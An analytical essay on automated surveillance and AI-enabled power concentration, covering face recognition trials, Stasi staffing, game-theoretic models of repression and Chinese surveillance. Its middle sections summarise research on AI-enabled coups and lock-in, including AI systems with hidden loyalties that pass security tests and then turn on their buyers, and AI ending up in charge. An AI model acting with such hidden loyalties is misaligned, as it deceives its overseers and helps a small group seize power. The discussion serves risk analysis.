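# Does automated surveillance work, and could AI make it a means of concentrating power?

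## What automated surveillance is and why its cost bears on power

Automated surveillance is monitoring in which software, not a person, identifies people or vehicles or interprets what people do or say. A street camera counts if software compares the faces it records with photographs of wanted people, but not if a detective looks through the recordings after a robbery. Number-plate readers, which check the plates of passing cars against a database, also count. Police forces use these systems to find suspects, and some governments also use them to find critics.

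Until recently, the number of people a state could watch depended on how many others it could pay or persuade to do the watching. Somebody had to follow suspects, open letters, listen to recordings and write reports, which somebody else then had to read. If software does most of that work, the state can watch far more people for the same money. That might make streets safer, but it might also let a government keep track of everyone who could oppose it, without needing the cooperation of the thousands of people the job used to take.

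Bankston and Soltani, an American lawyer and a technologist, made an early attempt to price that labour in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They started from *United States v. Jones*, a case in which five Supreme Court justices wrote that 28 days of GPS tracking amounted to a search under the Fourth Amendment, and estimated the hourly cost of each way of following a person. Reason's *The Surveillance State, Now at Bargain-Basement Prices*, a magazine article about the paper, gives the main figures as $50 for each agent on foot, $105 to tail a car with another car, and as little as pennies for a GPS device. A "stingray", which locates mobile phones, still cost $105 an hour because police needed so many staff to deploy it. New equipment made tracking much cheaper only when it also reduced the need for staff. Soltani (2014), in *The Cost of Surveillance*, summarised the legal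 test the two proposed, under which courts should treat a new technique as a breach of the privacy people reasonably expect if it makes tracking ten times cheaper. The proposal rests on the idea that the expense of tracking had been protecting people.

### The four steps

Surveillance as a whole involves more than tracking a car, which is fairly simple. An agency has to collect a record, such as footage or a phone call, and identify the person in it. It then has to interpret what that person is doing or saying and respond, for instance by sending an officer or opening a file.

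Older cameras automate only the collection of footage. Face recognition and number-plate readers also automate identification, on a scale that officers with photographs could never reach. In 2024, live face recognition systems scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales, according to POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science. But a match establishes only who somebody is. Working out what they are doing, such as whether a man outside a ministry is waiting for a bus or for other demonstrators, takes interpretation, which for a long time only humans could do.

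Language models can do much of this interpreting. They are programs trained on huge amounts of text, and they can read, summarise and answer questions about new text. Given a month of someone's messages, a model can distinguish complaints about the rent from plans for a rent strike. Cruder software did some of this earlier. In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, Feldstein (2019) described algorithms that crawl social media for signs of opposition, and argued that AI matters most because it "integrates and enhances the functions of other technologies". A camera network, an identity database and a collection of intercepted messages are each of limited use until something combines them.

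People still do most of the responding. When London's Metropolitan Police tried out fixed face recognition cameras in Croydon, staff monitored them remotely, but officers in the street made the stops and arrests, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Some responses don't need an officer, such as refusing someone a bus pass. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) describes Chinese "smart city" systems that let the authorities grant or deny a person everything from bus passes to passports.

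### How face recognition works

The software finds a face in an image and turns its features into a numerical template. It compares that template with the templates of known people and gives each pair a similarity score. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the software discards every comparison that scores below it. In live facial recognition, it compares the faces of passers-by in real time with a watchlist, the set of people the police have told it to look for. A score above the threshold produces what the College of Policing's *Terminology* calls an alert, and an officer then decides whether to approach the person. A false alert is a match the system reports for someone who is not on the watchlist. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people on the list and also produces more false alerts; raising it does the reverse. (Police also use the technology after the event, comparing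 a suspect's picture with stored records. The software then returns a list of the most similar faces for an operator to check.)

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured this trade-off for one product. The laboratory used video from 2022, in which 401 recruits, a mix of acting extras and police cadets, walked among the crowd past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. The testers knew who had walked past, so they could count the people the software missed, which a police force cannot do in normal use. They compared the video with about 180,000 custody photographs, adding the recruits' pictures to measure detection and leaving them out to measure false alerts. The software found 93.8% of the recruits on the list at a threshold of 45 on the product's scale, and 83.1% at 63. Over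 nearly 4,000 passes by recruits who were not on the list, it raised 48 false alerts at 45 and none at 63.

The length of the watchlist also matters, because each extra face is another chance of an accidental resemblance. For a list of 18,000, closer to what police really use, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 830 passers-by at a threshold of 45, and one for every 5,700 at 55. About 38,000 people passed the cameras on the busiest day of filming in Oxford Street. At these rates, a day like that would produce about 46 false alerts at the lower threshold and about seven at the higher.

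At a threshold of 45, with the full list, the false alert rate was 5.02% for Black women and 0.12% for white people. At 55, only three recruits had any false alerts, too few to compare groups. The laboratory judged the software equitable at 55, but not at 50 with the list of 18,000. The threshold, which the police choose, affects both how many people are stopped by mistake and who they are. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, from the industry's trade press, reports that the laboratory recommends 0.64 on the zero-to-one scale police commonly use, that some forces use 0.6, and that police can go lower without asking a judge.

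### Crime control and political control

Surveillance can work against crime through deterrence, when people don't offend because they expect to be caught, or through apprehension, when it helps catch people during or after an offence. Arrest figures are evidence only of apprehension. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, and officers made 962 arrests, according to POST. Those are good results for a tool meant to find wanted people, but they don't show how many wanted people walked past without an alert, or whether anybody committed fewer crimes as a result. In April, Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026, *Police*) told Parliament that the department had not formally assessed the cameras' effect on local crime rates.

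Researchers often estimate a surveillance technology's effect using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted the technology with the change in places that did not. If burglary fell by 12% in districts with new cameras and by 8% in similar districts without them, the estimated effect of the cameras is a reduction of four percentage points. This assumes that burglary would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

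Surveillance can deter protest as well as crime. Nearly everyone gains when a burglary is deterred, but when people are too afraid to demonstrate, the government gains and those who wanted to be heard lose. The same software can serve crime control or political control, because it works the same way whether the names on its list belong to burglars or strike organisers. Feldstein describes a Malaysian security force that bought face recognition to spot people on criminal watchlists, and a plan in neighbouring Singapore to put cameras on every lamppost, which privacy advocates warned would help the government target its opponents.

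Preventive repression is action against opponents before they can organise, as opposed to force used on a protest under way. Frantz and colleagues give the example of detaining people whom software has picked out as likely dissidents. Preventive repression depends heavily on information, which dictators tend to be short of because fear makes subjects and officials hide what they really think. This is known as the information problem. Software that reads private messages might ease it, at least until people learn to be careful in those messages too.

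Entrenchment means that a ruler's or ruling group's hold on power becomes harder to end by protest, election, coup or succession. Power concentration means that a small group gains control over decisions that used to need the consent or cooperation of many. The two often occur together, but a party with two million loyal members can be deeply entrenched without power being especially concentrated, and a junta of five can hold all power and lose it within the year. Cheap surveillance could plausibly entrench a ruler by stopping opposition from forming. It could also concentrate power by freeing the ruler from depending on a large staff of watchers, any of whom could refuse, leak or change sides.

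### What it took in East Germany

The Stasi, communist East Germany's Ministry for State Security, is the usual benchmark for surveillance by human labour. Published figures for its staff vary a good deal, mostly because writers count different people.

About 91,000 people worked full time for East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, in 1989. Jedlitschka (2012), in *The Lives of Others*, calculates that this was one employee for every 180 citizens in a population of 16.4 million; the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. Not all of the Stasi's employees watched people. Gieseke, in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, notes that its personnel rules applied to everyone from the kitchen help to the minister, and the Bundesarchiv's *Introduction* to the ministry lists the ministry's own detention centres, armed forces and a foreign intelligence branch with 4,600 staff.

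Informers are harder to count. The Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* gives 189,000 by 1989, or about one for every 90 citizens. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (2013), a government answer to members of parliament, breaks down that total. The ministry itself counted 109,281 at the end of 1988. Historians reach the larger figure by adding some 63,000 people in two other categories (those who lent rooms for secret meetings and publicly loyal citizens who agreed to help) and about 15,000 informers for foreign intelligence, some of whom the ministry may already have counted.

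| People included | Number | Citizens per person |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 91,000 | 180 |
| Informers, ministry's own count | 109,281 | 150 |
| Informers, wider count | 189,000 | 87 |
| Staff and informers, ministry's own count | about 200,000 | 82 |
| Staff and informers, wider count | 280,000 | 59 |

Frantz and colleagues cite a figure of one spy for every 66 citizens, from a 1999 book by John Koehler. That is nearly 250,000 people, which is possible only if the total includes both staff and informers.

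Even the narrower counts probably overstate how many informers were active. The statistics count files, and many files registered as active lay untouched for long periods, according to the BStU archive agency's review, *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). In a sample of 502 usable files on secret meeting places, 245 involved no recruited civilian. The review describes this share as probably too high, since officers may have destroyed the files on real collaborators in 1989, and it advises against dropping whole categories from the total.

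By any of these counts, this was an enormous effort for a country of 16 million, and Frantz and colleagues are surely right that most dictatorships could not copy it. It did not save the regime. The ministry had turned towards preventive surveillance in the 1970s, but according to the Bundesarchiv it still failed to suppress dissatisfaction and opposition. Mass protests broke out in the autumn of 1989, and by January 1990 the government had to dissolve the Stasi. Secret police in other countries have a more mixed record, so the East German case is not enough to judge what surveillance achieves, though it does give a fair idea of what surveillance used to cost.

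People who study or run these systems disagree about what happens when that cost falls. Frantz and colleagues hold that dictatorships no longer need extensive manpower to monitor their citizens, which would remove an old limit on rulers. Others think people and organisations remain the limit, because somebody has to act on what the software finds, and officials can ignore it or use it for their own purposes. The British government, in the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, calls face recognition "a valuable tool to modern policing" and holds that the law can govern it. They disagree about whether surveillance prevents crime and protest or mainly helps to catch people afterwards, how much of the response software can take over, whether findings about crime also apply to political control, and whether courts, regulators and staff who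 refuse to take part can limit surveillance once expense no longer does.

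## The view that cheap monitoring removes a limit on rulers

Bankston and Soltani worried about police who could suddenly afford to follow a car for a month. Some political scientists and AI researchers, along with Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, have a larger worry. They think rulers have always depended on thousands of people to watch and control everyone else, and that AI could end this dependence. Their argument, with the steps separated, goes like this:

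1. Rulers need many people's cooperation. No dictator can find opponents, arrest them and run a state alone.
2. Watching and coercing a population takes a great deal of labour, so rulers can afford only so much of it.
3. The people who do this work can refuse orders, leak or change sides.
4. AI can do much of the work instead, cheaply and without refusing.
5. A small group with enough AI could therefore take or keep power with the consent of far fewer people than rulers needed before.

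Writers on present-day dictatorships mostly stress the cost of labour, while writers on future AI mostly stress that people can refuse orders. The second argument depends on much more capable machines, because software can already read messages but a machine that can replace a riot squad is still some way off.

### Why rulers need other people

Rulers clearly need helpers, but it is less clear that this need restrains them. A ruler with oil money may be able to pay for all the helpers he wants, and if most dictators could do that, there would be no limit for AI to remove.

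*The Digital Dictators* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), by the same political scientists as *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, makes the labour argument for a wider readership. It starts with the Stasi, which it says had between 500,000 and two million informers "according to some accounts". Even the lower figure is more than twice the archive's widest count, so the article overstates how much labour software would save, though the saving would still be huge. Its main point is that "no one has to pay a software program to monitor people's text messages". Software does cost money to run, but far less than salaries. The article adds that once people assume someone is monitoring them, they change their behaviour, and the regime has less need of violence.

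If the cost of labour was what held rulers back, dictatorships should have hired more watchers whenever they could afford to. Evidence that rich regimes deliberately kept their secret police small would count against this view. They might have done so because a large secret police can overthrow the ruler it works for. Software would reduce that risk too, but if fear of a coup was what limited them, the saving in wages would matter much less than the argument supposes.

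Dario Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocracies today are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and many people would refuse some orders. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives the example of a fully automated drone army, which could carry out unlawful orders that professional soldiers would be more likely to resist.

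Soldiers' refusal to follow orders has sometimes changed the outcome and sometimes not. In August 1991 a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In Beijing in 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators, and the army replaced him and cleared the square. A record of how often security forces have refused such orders, and how often refusal changed the outcome, would settle how much this protection matters. If refusal seldom made a difference, replacing soldiers with machines would remove little protection.

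The people who supervise today's surveillance systems may not do much to prevent abuse either. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in six countries, from Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China. One feature that made abuse easier was that users did not follow the rules on human review, so the review had no effect. The researchers found such features in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected a sharp difference. They studied only six systems, which they chose partly because enough public information existed in English, so the study cannot show how common ineffective review is. But it suggests that an agency may lose the benefit of human judgement while it still employs people to provide it.

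### What AI would replace

The fullest account of how a small group might exploit this is a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three routes to power, all of which assume AI that is more capable than people across a broad range of work. A head of state or military commander could replace personnel with AI systems loyal only to him, and would then not need to win over supporters. The leaders of an AI company could build systems secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass every security test and then turn on the government that bought them. A few officials could get sole access to AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking, and use it to gather power until nobody could stop them. Davidson and his co-writers think this could happen in an established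 democracy.

Ordinary coups need many conspirators, who have to trust one another and then persuade troops to follow them or at least stay in barracks. Plots often fail at this stage. Amodei warns that there could be too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also thinks democracies could lose protections they now take for granted, because the rules that stop armies and intelligence services from turning on their own citizens were written for organisations with large staffs.

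Surveillance matters because force is of little use to a ruler who doesn't know where to direct it. Amodei expects that powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. The US Department of War wanted Anthropic to drop its ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance. In his February 2026 statement on the dispute, Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records, which mean little individually, into a picture of anyone's life, and do it for the whole population.

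Amodei sells AI, which may incline him to think it very powerful, although he also lists AI companies among those who might misuse it. His claim about unspoken disagreement is the weakest part of the forecast. Unlike the National Physical Laboratory, which knew who its recruits were, a government has no true list of the people who privately dislike it, so it could not measure how often its software was wrong. A ruler might not care, as long as people were frightened, but arresting the wrong people would leave real opponents free and give loyal people a grievance.

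Two kinds of evidence would count against the claim that AI replaces the watchers and enforcers. The first is evidence that states that buy these systems still employ as many police and analysts as before, which would mean the software adds to human labour without removing the dependence on it. The second is evidence that AI can be made to refuse orders. Davidson and his co-writers recommend that developers build AI to follow rules against misuse and test it for hidden loyalties, and Amodei wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders. Whether AI refuses depends on whoever builds and controls it, but if these measures worked and rulers could not undo them, machines would refuse more reliably than soldiers do.

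### Why technology that helps both sides can favour the ruler

One objection is that the opposition has technology too. Demonstrators in Beijing used fax machines in 1989, and activists used social media in the Arab uprisings of 2011. If phones and software make both organising and spying cheaper, it isn't clear which side would gain.

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) addresses this with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. In its model, a government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into organising. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

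More repression raises *S(r)*, the chance that the government stops the group before it can organise. If the government fails, more organising raises *G(p)*, the chance that the opposition brings it down. So for the government to fall, prevention has to fail and then the opposition has to succeed:

chance that the government falls = [1 − *S(r)*] × *G(p)*

The government gets a payoff of 1 if it survives and 0 if it falls, minus what it spent on repression. The opposition gets 1 if the government falls and 0 otherwise, minus what it spent on organising. Better technology, *t*, lowers the cost of effort for both.

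The government represses more when it expects a more active opposition, because prevention becomes more valuable. The opposition organises less when it expects more repression, because it will probably never get to use what it has built. Better technology therefore always increases repression, both because repression becomes easier and because the opposition becomes more dangerous. It also always raises the chance that opponents are stopped early. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, since organising becomes easier but is likelier to be stopped.

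Dragu and Lupu work through a simple version in which *S(r)* = *r*, *G(p)* = *p*, and the costs are *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t*. The government's best choice is *r* = *tp*, and the opposition's is *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Together these give *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²), so the chance that the government falls is *t*/(1 + *t*²)². The table gives some values.

| Technology, *t* | Government stops the opposition early | Opposition wins if not stopped | Government falls |
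|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

At first, better technology makes the government less secure. Its risk of falling peaks at *t* = √(1/3), or about 0.58, and then declines towards zero. The opposition's effort keeps rising until *t* = 1, so between 0.58 and 1 the government becomes safer only because it represses more. At *t* = 4 the opposition tries exactly as hard as at *t* = 0.25, but it almost never gets the chance to act. Dragu and Lupu describe 0.58 as the point after which the opposition starts to give up, which is slightly off by their own formulas.

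They also consider technology that helps only one side. If it helps only the government, the risk of falling drops throughout. If it helps only the opposition, the government still represses more, and in the simple version its risk of falling eventually declines even then, but it is always worse off because it has to spend so much on repression. A ruler who can choose will therefore ban tools that only help activists and welcome tools that only help the police. Dragu and Lupu suggest WhatsApp as a possible example of the first sort and face recognition of the second. They infer that when such a ruler promotes a new technology, it probably makes his fall less likely. (This assumes he understands the technology, and they point out that activists often see its uses before officials do.)

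How far this applies to real countries depends on several assumptions. The most important is that the opposition cannot hide. The chance of early prevention depends only on the government's effort, so a group that puts more effort into encryption or secret meetings is no harder to catch. If technology also made people harder to find, the result could reverse. Repression in the model also discourages opponents and never angers anyone into joining them. In the simple version, the government can get as close as it likes to certain success. If no amount of effort could stop more than 80% of opposition groups, the government's risk of falling would reach a low of 8% at *t* = 2 and climb back to 20% by *t* = 5, as organising kept getting easier and the government could do no more to prevent it.

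The government in the model is also a single player. Dragu and Lupu know that leaders have to pay their agents and that agents may shirk, but they treat this as part of the cost of repression. So the model supports the claim that cheap monitoring helps rulers, but it doesn't cover whether soldiers refuse orders. *t* also doesn't correspond to anything a researcher could measure in a real country, so nobody can tell which side of the peak Egypt, for example, is on.

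*Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, a shorter piece by Dragu and Lupu for general readers, uses Egypt as its example. Hosni Mubarak's government was not very good at digital surveillance and censorship, and fell to a protest movement in 2011. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government learned from this, invested in both, and has faced no comparable movement. Dragu and Lupu say only that preventive repression "may be part of the reason". They are right to be cautious, because Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of protesters in a single day in August 2013, shortly after Sisi's coup, and fear of a repeat could explain equally well why no such movement has formed since.

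The model does give a good reason to be careful with evidence about protest. A researcher who measures the success rate of only the movements that got started misses those that surveillance prevented, and so will understate how much technology helps the regime. Similarly, a fall in killings and torture need not mean that governments have become less willing to use violence, since a government that prevents demonstrations has no demonstrators to attack. Dragu and Lupu offer this as a partial explanation for the worldwide decline in violent abuses.

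If this view is right, large opposition movements should emerge less often in autocracies as monitoring gets cheaper, other things being equal. This can be tested, at least roughly. If such movements kept emerging at the old rate in countries that had invested heavily in surveillance, the view would be wrong about something important. Kendall-Taylor and her co-writers, quoted in Democracy Digest, report that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. That fits this prediction, but the end of the Cold War also removed a good deal of foreign sponsorship for coups, so the timing alone can't show that digital tools are responsible.

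### A regime that sees all dissent

Dictators sometimes fall because they misjudge how unpopular they are. Augusto Pinochet called a referendum on his rule over Chile in 1988, confident that he would win, and lost. After 15 years of repression, he had few ways to tell support from fear. Dragu and Lupu think newer technology could ease this problem. A government could never afford to listen to every land-line call, and it cannot learn what viewers think from state television. But it can let people complain on a searchable, centrally controlled internet, read the complaints, and remove only the posts that might bring crowds together. It can also keep the economic benefits it would lose by banning modern communications.

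If automated surveillance works well enough, a regime might outlast the usual causes of collapse. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses that term for a totalitarian regime that keeps power for centuries or millennia. Most totalitarian regimes so far have lasted only a few decades. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) makes the most careful case that stable totalitarianism is possible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lock-in means that some important feature of the long-run future, previously open, becomes more or less settled.

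The Forethought researchers ask whether AGI could deal with each of the things that have made institutions unstable in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological and social change, and rebellion from within. Surveillance mainly deals with rebellion. AI systems would let a dominant institution cheaply watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

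The researchers argue that copying could solve the problem of a ruler's death. A human successor may have his own ideas, but an AI system with the founder's goals could be stored in many places with error correction, so almost nothing would be lost over time. If one copy began to drift after years of new experience, the institution could start a fresh copy from the original to act as judge, or take a majority vote among many copies. A sufficiently conservative institution could guard against social change by stopping research or philosophical argument that might disturb its values. To rule out foreign intervention, the researchers assume that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically.

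This is a claim about what would be feasible, and Forethought's researchers mostly leave aside how likely it is. The outcome would require a lot to go right, including solving the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its owners intend, which nobody has done yet. The lack of a solution doesn't reassure the researchers, because they think the AI systems themselves may end up in charge if people keep building more capable AI without one.

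Amodei describes a version that doesn't need a single world power. Several blocs with powerful AI could each repress their own people while being unable to conquer one another, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This would be easier for a ruler to achieve, but foreign powers would still exist and might one day help an opposition or win a war. The people controlling the AI systems could also disagree over who should give the instructions, even if there were only five of them.

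No one can observe whether a regime lasts a thousand years, but shorter-run evidence would bear on the argument. If the governments with the best surveillance kept losing power to rivals within the ruling elite, or collapsed when a leader died, then detecting dissent among ordinary people would not be enough for lock-in. The argument would then depend on its more speculative parts, such as copying the ruler's goals into machines.

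### Rule-breaking and social change

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney have a related worry, which applies even if nobody seizes power. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), they imagine systems that notice every instance of littering or jaywalking and fine the offender immediately. They argue that surveillance changes behaviour most when the response is personal, an authority stands behind it, and people aren't sure what will get them into trouble. AI can combine all three pressures. People then censor themselves and conform, as they do under dictatorships, without anyone having to arrest them.

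The original part of Schneier and Penney's argument concerns laws that later generations decide were wrong. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal, and most people thought they were immoral. Many people came to accept them while they were still illegal, and the law changed only after that. For opinion to change, enough people had to break the law and get away with it for others to see that little harm followed. Schneier and Penney conclude that if surveillance stops this kind of experiment, social progress becomes impossible.

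The claim that perfect enforcement would make legal reform impossible is too strong. Same-sex marriage is at least a partial counterexample, since nobody could contract a legally recognised one anywhere before the Netherlands allowed it in 2001. Campaigners won it by argument, although it surely helped that people by then knew gay couples who had once been breaking the law. People can also learn from what other places allow. If one country or state tolerates marijuana, its neighbours can look at the results without anyone at home breaking a rule, so perfect enforcement would have to extend to every jurisdiction to prevent this. The argument is strongest for a practice that is banned everywhere and that people must see to accept.

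A banned practice that won acceptance where the police caught almost everyone who tried it would be evidence against this argument. Such cases are hard to find, mainly because no police force has ever caught almost all offenders. The legal changes that Schneier and Penney cite all happened under patchy enforcement, and their essay gives no way to estimate how patchy enforcement must be to allow such changes. A system that catches half of all offenders might still leave plenty of room for a counterculture, or it might deter the respectable people whose example persuades others.

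## The view that people and organisations remain the limit

A ruler could govern with almost no one's help only if software could take over the work of informers, censors and police officers. Several scholars who study China, which has some of the most elaborate surveillance in the world, doubt that it can. Some think watching a population takes an organisation no government can buy. Others think frightened people produce misleading data, so the ruler's software learns the wrong things. A third argument is that surveillance can provoke the dissent it is supposed to prevent.

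Each argument could be right without the others, and they partly conflict. Minxin Pei, the political scientist who makes the argument about organisation, thinks China watches its people more capably than any other dictatorship, past or present. But the argument about data implies that this surveillance leaves the leadership badly informed.

### The people behind China's cameras

Figures on the scale of Chinese surveillance are hard to find, so Pei (2023), in *The Sentinel State*, pieced together local ones. China has nearly 3,000 county-level governments, and most publish yearbooks of their achievements, including in law enforcement, which sometimes include sensitive details by mistake. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he uses these disclosures to estimate that 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, are ordinary informants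 (*xinxiyuan*). Most are unpaid. The estimate excludes the specialised informants whom the police recruit themselves.

Pei told China Books Review that few people in China are on the payroll for surveillance but a huge number do it. China seems to have about as many informants per head as East Germany did, even without counting those the police run, but a much smaller paid staff. Pei calculates that China would have about 8.5 million secret police at the Stasi's ratio of staff to citizens, whereas it has about 2 million uniformed police of every kind.

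The party can do this because it has members and branches almost everywhere. Its political-legal committees, which oversee domestic security at every level of the state, divide the work among the police, universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies. Much of the work is checking where particular people are. Pei estimates that two programmes keep between 7.3 and 12.7 million people on their lists, including repeat petitioners and former soldiers. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the National People's Congress, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Doing that for everyone on the lists would take more than 36 million people.

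Deng, Demes and Chen describe the lowest level of this organisation in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*. Under "grid management", which a Beijing district first tried in 2004, officials divide a community into cells and give each cell a supervisor, a police officer and assistants. The staff report through a phone app to a township command centre, which sends reinforcements if there is an incident. By the end of 2016, 93% of communities had adopted the system. In one part of Beijing, hundreds of couriers joined as volunteers, and officials fitted their delivery rounds into the grid.

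New technology has often brought in more human watchers. A project called Bright-as-Snow lets police, local officials and security volunteers view street camera footage and face recognition results on ordinary televisions and phones. The internet regulator has recruited volunteers to report forbidden posts. They far outnumber its own staff, and their reports leave the internet police more time for known dissidents.

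Pei's estimate is uncertain because he extrapolates from the counties that disclosed information, which may not be typical, and relies on documents in which officials advertise their work. Officials who sign up 5,000 informants have a reason to say so even if none of them ever reports anything. The Stasi's files had the same problem. Pei also admits that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works, because procurement records show what equipment governments bought but not what it does. His claim that labour is the backbone of the system therefore compares people he could count with technology whose use he mostly couldn't observe.

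Pei makes a good case that labour still limited the Chinese state when he wrote his book. He thinks the system could become overwhelmed if a long slump drove another 1% of the population into protest or other hostile activity. People who fear AI surveillance also think that watching people takes a great deal of labour, but they disagree with Pei about whether software can remove that limit. His doubts are mostly about cameras and phones, which miss what people do in private and which anyone can evade by wearing a mask or leaving a phone at home. These doubts apply less to software that reads messages and writes reports, which became good at those tasks only around the time he finished the book.

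Law (2026), a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that it is unclear whether AI has made "stability maintenance", China's official term for domestic security work, much cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that this work cost 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget, but that estimate is too old to show the effect of recent AI.

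The disagreement probably matters most for countries without anything like the Chinese Communist Party. Pei thinks they can import the cameras but not the party, so they will not achieve the same control. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, agree that Chinese control depends on a dense network of local officials and committees, but they are more worried about other countries. A government that could never have built China's system can now buy key parts of it ready-made, and they judge that AI helps rulers on balance in countries that are becoming more autocratic. Both could be right, since Myanmar's junta, one of their examples, could make organising a strike much harder without matching Beijing's control.

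### What fear does to the data

Dragu and Lupu think newer technology could ease the dictator's information problem. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI will make it worse. Democracies make mistakes with software too, but voters, journalists and the people harmed can point them out. In an autocracy the leader sets the software's goals, officials supply the figures, and few people dare to complain.

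They give the example of software that learns to spot dissidents from arrest records and so picks out the kinds of people the police already suspected. The police then arrest more of them, and the new arrests go into the records, which makes the suspicion appear to have been right. Officials make matters worse by hiding bad news. China built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS epidemic of 2003, but when Covid appeared, the authorities in Wuhan bypassed it, punished the doctor who raised the alarm, and kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over.

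In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) described the arguments in the earlier essay as "plausibility claims" and thought that Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, had found real evidence for them. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. He reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI censorship becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises. People who fear punishment don't write forbidden things, so the software has few examples to learn from and fails to recognise such things when a crisis prompts people to write them.

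Adding more censored posts hardly improved the model, but adding Chinese speakers' posts from Twitter, where China's censors had no control, improved it significantly. Yang and Roberts (2023) therefore warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable to repressive AI, which makes the data problem less reassuring than it first sounds. Law thinks foreign posts help only partly, because people inside China use homophones and slang that emigrants don't. He advises Chinese speakers on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors get fewer examples of coded language.

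Censors have the most trouble with new ideas. Software can easily block a phrase once somebody has told it which one. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the prospect of living to 150. One WeChat user reported that a joke he then sent a colleague about "immortality" never arrived. But in November 2022, people protesting against China's Covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which contained nothing to block. Human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases, according to Law.

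Yang's test is probably out of date as a guide to what censors can do now. The company's model had to learn from posts what counts as sensitive. A current language model has already been trained on enormous amounts of uncensored text, and a censor can tell it in ordinary words what to look for, including a slogan that appeared this morning. This makes dissent much easier to recognise, but it does little to help a ruler learn what people think when they don't express it.

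Software that searches for unknown opponents has a separate problem, because real opponents are rare. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It would catch about ten of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only one flagged person in a thousand would be a threat. Among China's 1.4 billion people, it would raise 14 million false alarms, more than the total number of people Pei thinks are on the state's lists. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more real opponents, as with face recognition.

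Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but that is true only if accuracy stays at 99%. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in a hundred, there would be 100 false alarms for the ten real threats, and a small office could check those. Adding a second test would have the same effect if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but two programs trained on the same police records would tend to flag the same people. Anastasopoulos and Lian also concede that AI works well on people the state already suspects, and Pei says most Chinese surveillance targets such people.

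One objection to the whole argument is that rulers no longer have to rely on what people say. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) lists other sources, such as location data from SIM cards, browsing records from internet providers, and government services that log each dealing a citizen has with them. People can easily fake praise for the leader online, but to hide their movements they would have to leave their phones at home, pay in cash and perhaps stay away from friends, and a sudden gap in the record could itself look suspicious.

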